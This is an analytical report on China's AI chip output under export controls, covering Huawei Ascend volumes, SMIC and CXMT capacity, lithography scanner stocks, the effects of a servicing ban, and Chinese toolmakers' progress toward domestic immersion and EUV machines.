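| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
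| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

The smuggled share is the least certain part. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

At a 40% yield, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in this table need about 3,900 wafers a month. The 910Cs need another 2,800 if SMIC makes all their dies, and fewer if some come from TSMC's stock. Phones probably need more wafers than either. Huawei says it has shipped over 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023. If each contains a chip of about 140 mm² and 70% of the chips work, that comes to roughly 8,000 wafers a month.

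Huawei's total would then be around 15,000 wafers a month. Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 would leave little capacity for other Chinese AI chip designers, which matches the shortage that Liang and Li (2026) describe in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. The 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would leave three-quarters of capacity for other customers, and a shortage would be hard to explain. I therefore think the true output of working 7 nm lines is closer to the low estimate, though this calculation depends on guesses about yield.

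Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. At its annual conference in September 2026, Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", and that Huawei therefore had no plan for a full international launch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports the remark, which Xu made to Reuters, and attributes the shortage to SMIC's slow expansion at 7 nm. Huawei had also recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, which is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

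The word "capacity" in Xu's statement could refer to SMIC's wafers, packaging or memory. Huawei told customers that prices rose because components were in short supply, but it did not say which components, so its statements do not show what the limit is.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

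Chinese companies stocked up on memory before the American control of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would run out of stacks by the end of the year and could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory.

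Huawei has partly avoided the shortage of high-bandwidth memory with the Ascend 950PR, which does without the standard kind and probably uses something close to the memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR's memory is slower, delivering 1.6 terabytes a second against 4 for the 950DT, which has the same processor dies. Slower memory matters much more when an AI model generates an answer than when it processes a user's request, because generating an answer requires fetching the model's stored parameters again for every word or so, while processing a request is mostly calculation. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing requests and saves the scarcer memory for the 950DT. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fall to 750,000, which is consistent with what Patel and colleagues predicted.

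CXMT is China's main hope for more high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The supply of finished processors will lag behind, by about five months if Epoch AI's assumption about the time from starting a memory wafer to finishing a Huawei Ascend processor is right. CXMT's high-bandwidth memory is also about two generations behind the best, and Huawei must share it with other Chinese chip designers.

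CXMT's ordinary memory is improving faster. When Ahmad and Wagner opened the top version of Huawei's Mate 80 phone, they found CXMT memory in some units and Samsung memory in others. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory process and two denser phone memory chips, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A denser process should eventually help CXMT make high-bandwidth memory too, because that memory consists of stacks of the same kind of chip. But CXMT still has to drill connections through the chips, stack them and get most of the stacks to work.

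Patel and colleagues noted that China's requests in trade talks were consistent with this. Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

### Chinese output against Nvidia's

Comparing Huawei and Nvidia by the number of processors they make overstates Huawei's relative computing power, because Nvidia's processors are much faster. Epoch AI converts both companies' chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100.

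| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's computing output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese-made AI computing, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 5% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be lower if compared with the output of all American designers, since Google and AMD also make AI processors.

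If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share would be far lower still, and Epoch AI expects its output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. In an optimistic scenario where Chinese memory makers expand very quickly, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Chips can reasonably be compared on more than peak speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Ascend does less than a third as much calculation per dollar but matches the B300 on memory speed per dollar, which matters when an AI model is writing answers. Huawei also makes up for weak processors by linking many more of them. Its new systems connect up to 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, but distant processors in Huawei's network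 communicate more slowly.

Because of software, though, the 4% figure probably understates the real gap in training. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese AI companies still trained mostly on Nvidia processors and used Chinese ones to run the finished models.

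### What each camp can take from this

Supporters of strict controls can fairly say that the controls have worked. China has the engineers, the money and the customers, yet its output is about a twentieth of Nvidia's. Much of what Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 relied on TSMC dies and Samsung memory that got past the rules or arrived just before the rules took effect.

But the figures support some controls better than others. The controls on EUV and high-bandwidth memory have clearly hurt China. The case for banning older immersion scanners is less direct, because Huawei's Ascend chips use perhaps 7,000 wafers a month and memory is holding them back as well. The best argument for a ban is that CXMT needs these scanners to expand its memory production, so a ban that slowed CXMT would also slow Huawei. SMIC's wafer output could later limit Huawei more than memory does if Chinese memory output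 grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects.

For the Dutch government and ASML, the gap is evidence that the ban on EUV accounts for most of the controls' effect. Fouquet's point that Chinese fabs mainly make mainstream chips also holds, since SMIC expected to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026, much of it probably for older nodes. But that offers limited reassurance, because all the wafers for a year's Ascend chips would take up only about a sixth of that expansion. A fab could therefore divert enough scanners to make a significant number of advanced chips without much effect on its ordinary business.

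Critics of denial can cite SMIC's results. Its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) argues that the sanctions have given it a captive market for AI chips. SMIC's net profit rose 123% in the third quarter from a year earlier. The pro-Beijing Global Times draws the same conclusion in *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, which argues that tighter rules have sped up China's effort to do without American chips.

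SMIC's profits are weaker evidence for the critics' case than they seem. According to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, Zhao credited the strong quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, most of which do not need a 7 nm process. Demand for these chips has risen everywhere with the AI boom. The licensing of N+3 to Hua Hong is stronger evidence, because it makes a Chinese process developed without EUV available to more than one manufacturer.

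### What would narrow the range

A teardown of several Ascend 950s would help most, because it could confirm which process SMIC used, who made the memory and when. Counting the circuits Huawei had switched off in each die would also give a rough idea of the yield. Public estimates of the yield from outside the companies rest on anonymous remarks at best. Applying Ahmad and Wagner's density measure to a teardown of the Kirin 9050 would show how much of Huawei's 54% gain comes from stacking.

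The main unknown about volume is how many 7 nm wafers SMIC actually starts each month, rather than how many it could start if its lines were complete. DeepSeek's data centre offers a partial check, because 160,000 installed Ascend 950DTs would show that Huawei had made at least that many. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that the memory maker CXMT was preparing what would probably be China's largest stock market listing by a chip company. If the prospectus reported high-bandwidth memory separately from ordinary memory, its figures would replace the estimate on which the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 mostly depend.

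## What would happen if new machines and repairs were cut off?

Forecasts of Chinese chip output assume that fabs can keep their scanners running, and the more ambitious forecasts assume that they can also buy more. The MATCH Act would put both assumptions in doubt. How soon a cut-off of new machines or repairs would affect fabs depends on how many scanners they already own.

### How many scanners China has

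Published counts run from under 200 to about 1,400 because they cover different machines and different years.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 | Every ASML lithography and measurement machine installed in China since 1998 | November 2023 |
| At least 340 | "DUV machines" in Chinese fabs, almost certainly immersion only | December 2026 |
| More than 300 | DUV machines running in Chinese fabs | October 2026 |
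| About 180 | DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024 | End of 2024 |
| About 90 | Immersion scanners bought in 2024 | 2024 |

The largest figure comes from TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). It includes machines that measure wafers but don't print on them, and Yicai Global's *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says* shows that it counts machines installed since ASML entered China in 1998. Most of these machines may not be used to make advanced chips, as Liang and Hsiao note in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*.

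The Hindustan Times figure of 340 is harder to interpret because the term DUV also covers dry scanners, which work in air, and 340 is too small to include them. The American Enterprise Institute counts 374 DUV scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion models, and estimates that about 90 of the immersion models went to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China also bought most of ASML's dry scanners that year, which would mean more than 120. Chinese fabs would then have bought over 210 DUV scanners in 2024 alone, on top of 25 years of earlier purchases.

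The figure of 340 fits the other evidence if it counts immersion scanners. If China took a third of ASML's immersion output in 2025 and 2026, it has added about 175 scanners since the end of 2023, which matches the claim that its fleet has more than doubled. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines from 2024 to early 2026 at more than $13 billion, enough for about 160 advanced immersion scanners at ASML's average price. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates 180 imports from 2021 to 2024, which also makes sense only for immersion machines. The 340 may include scanners in Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs, in which case Chinese-owned companies have fewer.

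Headlines in November 2023 wrongly said that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, and the figure still circulates. ASML told Tom's Hardware that it was a mistranslation of the company's target for yearly worldwide output (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese buyers had plenty of warning, because the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an informal deal on lithography controls in January 2023, eight months before the first Dutch rule took effect and 20 months before the Netherlands extended it to older immersion models. Between 2022 and 2024, China's share of ASML's immersion sales nearly tripled, to 70%, and its share of all ASML's machine sales rose from about 15% to 40%. Tokyo Electron also sold heavily to China. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports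 to China* (2025) gives China's share of 2024 revenue, including services, as 36% at ASML and 44% at Tokyo Electron.

The first Dutch rule did not affect most of this trade. In November 2023, ASML expected that the products it could no longer ship to China the following year would account for only 10% to 15% of its 2023 sales there, according to TMTPost. Buyers turned to the next-best models instead.

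Fear of controls probably explains only part of the rise. China also bought most of ASML's dry scanners in 2023 and 2024, although no government controlled them by type. Some buyers may have expected the control lists to keep growing, but Chinese companies were also building many ordinary fabs.

Sales to China have fallen less since then than China's share of ASML's revenue. ASML expects that share to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, which works out at a drop in sales from about €9.5 billion to about €8.9 billion. The share has dropped mainly because other customers are buying more. It was only about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and recovered to 23% of machine sales in the third, when lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill. The recovery could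 be another rush to buy, but one quarter is thin evidence.

### If sales of new scanners stopped

IO+ reported in November 2026 that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If Congress passes the Act in December and allies get eight months to respond, controls would start around August 2027. The stockpile would last until late 2029, or longer if the two companies keep buying until controls start. This makes it less likely that a ban would soon cut off new Chinese memory supply, which the Hindustan Times warned could happen.

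A stored scanner is useful only if the fab can also get the supporting equipment. SMIC has said it bought key machines early but lacks that equipment. This constraint has eased, though. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* found that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC had replaced foreign etching, deposition, polishing and measuring machines with Chinese ones, and that lithography was the remaining hurdle.

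At 7 nm, a fab without EUV would need about one immersion scanner for every 10,000 wafers it makes a year, if immersion scanners did all the exposures at half their theoretical speed. The American Enterprise Institute puts the maximum output of the newer version of ASML's NXT:1980 at 2.4 million exposures a year. It counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, and a fab without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them, for a total of at most roughly 120 exposures per wafer.

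| 7 nm wafers per month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei's upper figure for early 2026) | 24 |
| 100,000 (Chinese target within one to two years) | 120 |
| 500,000 (further capacity targeted by 2030) | 600 |

These numbers are rough, and most of the fleet is used to make other chips. Current 7 nm production would occupy about 7% of 340 scanners, so a ban on new ones would have little effect on Huawei's AI processors in the next couple of years. But the 2030 target would take almost twice the present fleet, so a sales ban would put it out of reach unless Chinese companies can supply scanners in large numbers by then.

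The ban would hurt ASML first, putting up to $9 billion of its sales in China at risk. In China, it would first hurt companies that planned to expand but had not stockpiled machines. These are probably smaller foundries making 28 nm and older chips, the companies the US government worries about least.

### What keeps a scanner running

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. The American Enterprise Institute says specialized maintenance is due about every six months.

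The light source needs the most regular attention. The laser's gas runs down and its parts wear out, so an engineer has to replace the laser or its components. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could supply these if Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped, but that does not show it has done so across a large fleet.

The optics last much longer but are far harder to replace. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. A Chinese fab with a damaged lens would need a replacement from Zeiss or a working lens from another scanner.

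Calibration keeps the overlay error small. A scanner that has drifted a nanometre or two can still print many older chips but spoils 7 nm ones. Calibration relies on ASML's software as well as its engineers. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, outside repair companies are unlikely to be able to fully replace the proprietary software and process settings, and limits on maintenance are likely to have a more lasting effect than a ban on new machines.

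### Would fabs fail within 18 months?

Forecasts differ on what would happen without ASML's engineers. IO+ writes that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months, while ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would stop working altogether within a year.

In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's scanners might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would not renew ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts on its best immersion models when they expired at the end of that year. But ChinaTalk found in 2026 that the Netherlands was still allowing ASML to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, so the forecast has not been tested.

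The milder claim is plausible. With maintenance due every six months, a scanner would miss two or three rounds in 12 to 18 months, and small losses of accuracy substantially reduce the share of large chips that work. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis has estimated about 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's 7 nm process. At that rate, by the usual formula for random defects, 57% of the 400 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 would work. If poor maintenance doubled the defects, only 33% would, and SMIC would have to process 75% more wafers to make the same number of processors. The yield of a 140 mm² phone chip would fall less, from 82% to 68%.

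The case for outright collapse is much weaker, mainly because people hired in China do much of the repair work. ASML had over 1,600 employees and 12 warehouses in China in 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *ASML to Add 600 DUV Machines to China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity* (2023). According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers locally, and subcontractors do some of the work. If ASML left, Chinese fabs could hire these people, at a premium. The specialists ASML sometimes sends from the Netherlands for difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

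Parts are a bigger problem than people, but they can be bought unofficially. Unauthorised vendors are common in the chip industry, and Chinese fabs have spent two years upgrading their scanners through unofficial channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. China's experimental EUV machine reportedly contains parts from old ASML machines and others that intermediaries bought second-hand, the AI Futures Project notes. Getting parts this way for one prototype is much easier than supplying hundreds of scanners every week.

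Chinese chipmakers could also strip some scanners for parts to repair others. If they stripped a quarter of the fleet, about 255 machines would remain, over ten times what current 7 nm output seems to need. SMIC owns only some of them, but it could assign its best machines and engineers to AI chips, so that most of the lost output would be memory and older chips. A problem that affected every scanner at once, such as the loss of ASML's software support, would be much harder to work around.

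I think yields are likely to fall within 18 months if ASML's help ends completely, but a general shutdown is unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* cites Bernstein analysts, who were more pessimistic and thought the April bill could make maintenance in Chinese fabs nearly impossible.

### What happened when American servicing stopped

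Since October 2022, a US rule has left American toolmakers little chance of getting a licence to service advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC has nevertheless moved on to its N+3 process. Its advanced lines should have stopped by the middle of 2024 if losing the manufacturer's engineers shut fabs down within 18 months. YMTC, whose flash memory had passed the rule's 128-layer threshold, has since taken market share from Samsung and SK Hynix in China.

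This is good evidence that Chinese fabs can adapt, but they had help they would not have with scanners. Tokyo Electron could sell and repair machines that compete with the American ones, and Chinese toolmakers could supply others. YMTC had been replacing American technology since 2019. The American cut-off was also incomplete, because Commerce kept approving some sales to SMIC and its affiliates.

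No Chinese fab has had to run its scanners without ASML. In July 2024 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed that the company still had staff inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. The nearest comparison is the limit on Cymer's American-made laser modules, which ASML cannot send to an advanced Chinese fab without an American licence. SMIC has kept its scanners working despite that limit, perhaps with Gigaphoton's lasers or parts already in China, but it has had ASML's engineers on hand.

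### Why a licence could work differently from a ban

The compromise that Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 would let ASML service restricted scanners with American permission. Under a ban, ASML would have to withdraw its staff, and Chinese companies could hire them straight away. Under a licence rule, many might stay with ASML, which would still know where its scanners are and what condition they are in.

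Officials could also approve or refuse each servicing job separately. They might allow repairs on a 28 nm line but not on a 7 nm line, or let ASML restore a scanner to its old speed but not upgrade it. Washington would then have the same leverage over fabs that the Dutch have through spare parts, and a ban would give up that leverage.

All this depends on officials granting some of the licences. Trading Center points out that being allowed to apply does not guarantee approval, and under a presumption of denial the rule would come close to a ban. Slow decisions could have much the same effect. Commerce made no decision on about a third of one toolmaker's applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, either leaving them pending or returning them. A fab can more easily wait a year for a new scanner than for repairs to one it uses every day.

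Even if Washington granted licences generously, Chinese fabs would have reason to prepare for refusal by hoarding parts and training their own engineers. The form of the licence would affect how urgently they did so. A yearly licence like those of Samsung and SK Hynix would let ASML continue repairs much as it does now, while a separate application for each part could leave a scanner idle for months.

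## How soon can China make its own chipmaking machines?

The sooner Chinese companies can replace foreign chipmaking machines, the less a cut-off would hurt China in the long run. Chinese companies already supply etching, deposition and cleaning machines to the country's main chipmakers. But they have only begun to deliver immersion scanners, which are still being tested, and their one known EUV machine has not yet made a chip.

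### How much of the home market they have

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth to over a quarter since 2021. Other estimates also show growth but differ on the level. The China Semiconductor Industry Association reports 35% for 2025, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) also implies 35% for 2025, but up from 25% in 2021, a much slower gain than Bernstein's.

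World sales figures offer a check. In CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), Chinese companies have 10.2% of the 2025 world market for etching and cleaning machines, and they sell mostly at home. Foreign companies have the other 89.8%. Lam Research, the leader in etching, earned 34% of its revenue in China in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. If the other foreign suppliers sold a similar share there, the Chinese firms' part of their home market was

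$$\frac{10.2}{10.2 + 0.34 \times 89.8} \approx 25\%$$

The same calculation for deposition, using Applied Materials' 30%, gives about 27%. Both results are close to Bernstein's figure and well below the association's figures for etching and deposition, which are above 40%. The association may be measuring share by number of machines rather than by money spent, which would raise the share of cheaper Chinese models. The table also includes estimates from the market researcher Yole Group and from the Chinese trade publication Ijiwei, whose figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip*.

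| Type of machine | Industry association, share in China | Yole Group, share in China | Ijiwei, share in China | CSET, share of world market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | over 40% | over 30%, with cleaning | 50% to 60% for older chips | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Deposition | over 40% | over 30% | 20% to 30% | 9.8% |
| Polishing | no figure | over 30% | no figure | 12.6% |
| Inspection and metrology | 25% | about 12% | no figure | no figure |
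| Lithography | 18% | no figure | under 5% | 0.2% |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) wrongly ranks Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, fifth in the world, ahead of KLA. Naura's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $4 billion. KLA earned that much in China alone, a third of its total revenue.

### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

AMEC made 47% of Chinese firms' sales of etching machines in 2025 and Naura made 48%, according to Bernstein. AMEC is stronger in difficult etching. YMTC and CXMT use its machines in volume to make memory chips, and AMEC advertises others for processors at 5 nm and beyond, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024. Naura has installed about 3,000, and advanced Chinese fabs rely on them for the extra etching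 that multi-patterning requires.

Naura accounts for 65% of local firms' sales of deposition machines. It also makes more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines that grow oxide layers and spread impurities into the silicon, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. Piotech specialises in machines that use plasma to deposit films, and its share of those at YMTC rose from 15% to 30%.

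China's leading maker of wafer-cleaning machines is ACM Research, which is listed in the US but operates mainly in Shanghai. It had sales of $901 million in 2025, and the Russian technology site CNews reports that Hua Hong placed a large order with it for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines. In polishing machines, Hwatsing grew out of research at Tsinghua University and supplies SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT. CSET found that China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it thanks to Hwatsing.

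Inspection is China's weakest field after lithography. Skyverse, of Shenzhen, is the best-known Chinese specialist, but fabs still buy most of their inspection machines from KLA. SiCarrier, the toolmaker linked to Huawei, showed inspection and measuring machines in 2025. It says that most advanced Chinese fabs are using or testing its equipment, a claim that American Affairs could not verify.

Chinese toolmakers are winning customers partly by cutting prices. Hsiao (2026) shows in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of the ten listed companies increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. Piotech's profit fell 27% in the first half of 2025 because it was paying for new machines that customers were still testing. This is a common cost of entering the market, and state money helps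 to cover it.

### The immersion scanners

China's oldest scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), dates from 2002, when a state research programme commissioned it to build a DUV machine. According to the AI Futures Project, it sold about $50 million worth of 248 nm scanners in the early 2010s, then dropped the model because few fabs wanted it. SMEE had a prototype of its first 193 nm scanner, a dry machine for 90 nm chips, in 2011, but has sold hardly any since. It then missed a 2022 target for an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced online that the machine was ready, but soon deleted the post.

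SMEE has done better with simpler lithography machines for packaging. In 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES, which had delivered 500 machines by August. Sales like these probably explain most of the association's 18% share for lithography.

Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022 and half-owned by SiCarrier, was furthest ahead in immersion lithography. SMIC had begun testing Yuliangsheng's scanner by September 2025. The Financial Times compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2009. YMTC and CXMT had no part in that first test, though TrendForce relayed a second-hand report that Yuliangsheng was delivering three machines to three fabs.

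In July 2026 Reuters named a third company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first immersion scanners to enter low-volume production. The state-owned company has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital and appears to have absorbed engineers from its shareholders SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered the first five.

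The name came from a single anonymous source, and nobody has published the machine's speed or overlay. It reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. It is probably slower and less accurate than an ASML scanner. If it were as fast, 20 of them could process about 17,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, close to Nikkei's estimate of what China was processing in early 2026. Even a mediocre Chinese scanner would add some advanced capacity if SMIC used it for 28 nm chips, or for the easier layers of 7 nm chips, and moved its ASML scanners to the harder layers.

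The supply of parts is the immediate limit. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries held 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. The MATCH Act's April texts would cut off those parts, among other supplies.

Chinese substitutes exist for some of them. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype 193 nm laser, but it suits scanners for 65 and 90 nm chips. A scanner also needs a matching coater, and Kingsemi's coaters reach only the 28 nm generation. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, according to Tom's Hardware. The chairman of one supplier, Xuzhou B&C, expects volume production of the most important advanced resists to take another five years.

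### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine almost fills a factory floor and generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not yet made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce's summary.

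The team includes former ASML engineers. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that it used components from Nikon and Canon scanners, some bought at online auctions, as well as second-hand ASML parts. Most of the ASML parts are probably from DUV machines, because no EUV scanner is known to have reached China. Engineers can reuse a DUV machine's wafer-handling equipment, moving stages and vibration control in an EUV machine, but not its lenses, because EUV needs mirrors.

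American Affairs considers it highly likely that the prototype makes EUV light, but cautions that industry observers have seen no independent proof. Researchers elsewhere in China have built EUV light sources. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited one with an output of more than 15 watts. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and that it needs another three to five years to commercialise the technology.

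### From a light source to a sellable chip

**Power.** A resist needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to CafeF's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. At Langdao's 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long. The real gap is probably wider, because Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao may have measured its power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected the light. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's current machines.

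**Mirrors.** Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so under 3% is left after ten reflections. If each mirror reflected 65% instead, the wafer would receive less than half as much light, and the source would have to be about twice as powerful to compensate. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly shaped, or they blur the pattern, and tin from the plasma must not settle on them. Zeiss takes months to make and align a set. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads the Chinese effort, reportedly fed EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025 but remains well behind Zeiss in accuracy.

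**Overlay.** The machine has to keep its alignment steady while its parts warm up and its light flickers. ASML does this with software, refined over years of use in customers' fabs, that constantly measures and corrects small errors. Dismantling a machine does not reveal how to calibrate it, so former ASML engineers, who know how the parts work together, are probably most valuable here.

Each ASML EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. Zeiss keeps its chip optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, so China cannot simply become another customer. A fab also needs EUV photoresist, nearly flawless masks, and machines that draw the masks with electron beams. The leading makers of these mask-drawing machines are IMS, which Intel controls, and NuFlare of Japan. American Affairs found no Chinese company with a comparable machine proven in production.

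### How long ASML took

ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from its first demonstration machines to chips on TSMC's 5 nm process. Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best chipmakers helped it throughout.

| Year | ASML's EUV programme | Power of the light source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | An American industry consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 | |
| 2006–2008 | Demonstration machines go to research centres | about 10 watts |
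| 2010 | First full prototype, the NXE:3100 | up to 11 watts in use by 2012 |
| 2012 | Intel, TSMC and Samsung promise €1.38 billion for research and pay €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML | |
| 2017 | First machine for volume production, the NXE:3400B | 125 to 150 watts in early models |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV for 7 nm chips | 250 watts |
| 2020 | TSMC uses it for 5 nm chips | |

Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* describes the investment by ASML's customers, which came when the company had spent heavily and had little to show for it. Beijing can supply the money, but SMIC has less experience with the most advanced processes than TSMC had then, and fewer spare wafers for testing an unreliable machine.

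Other differences help China. ASML tried liquid xenon as its plasma source before settling on tin, so Chinese engineers know to skip xenon. They can read decades of published research, and hackers have stolen data from ASML. AI can help write control software and simulate experiments, but people must still do physical work such as polishing the mirrors.

### Money, purchasing rules and recruits

Beijing's main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund or "Big Fund", started with about 139 billion yuan in 2014. A second phase in 2019 had about 204 billion yuan and invested in toolmakers such as Naura, AMEC and Piotech. The third phase, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) and prioritises lithography. It has paid out slowly, partly because corruption scandals made officials cautious. Its known investments include 450 million yuan in Piotech. At the end of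 2025 Beijing also launched a venture capital fund that aims to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for advanced technology, including chips.

According to CNews, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that Beijing was preparing a further funding package of up to 500 billion yuan. The industry ministry already subsidises up to 15% of the price when fabs buy Chinese machines. But the industry's efforts are still scattered despite the funding. In March 2026 a founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC and Naura jointly described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". Aishengna looks like an attempt to reduce that fragmentation in lithography.

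Chinese officials usually reject new fab projects that would buy less than half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to American Affairs. Beijing has published no such rule, and the unofficial guidance is probably unwritten. Officials apply it mainly to older chips and make exceptions where no suitable Chinese machine exists, so it puts little pressure on advanced fabs to use a Chinese scanner.

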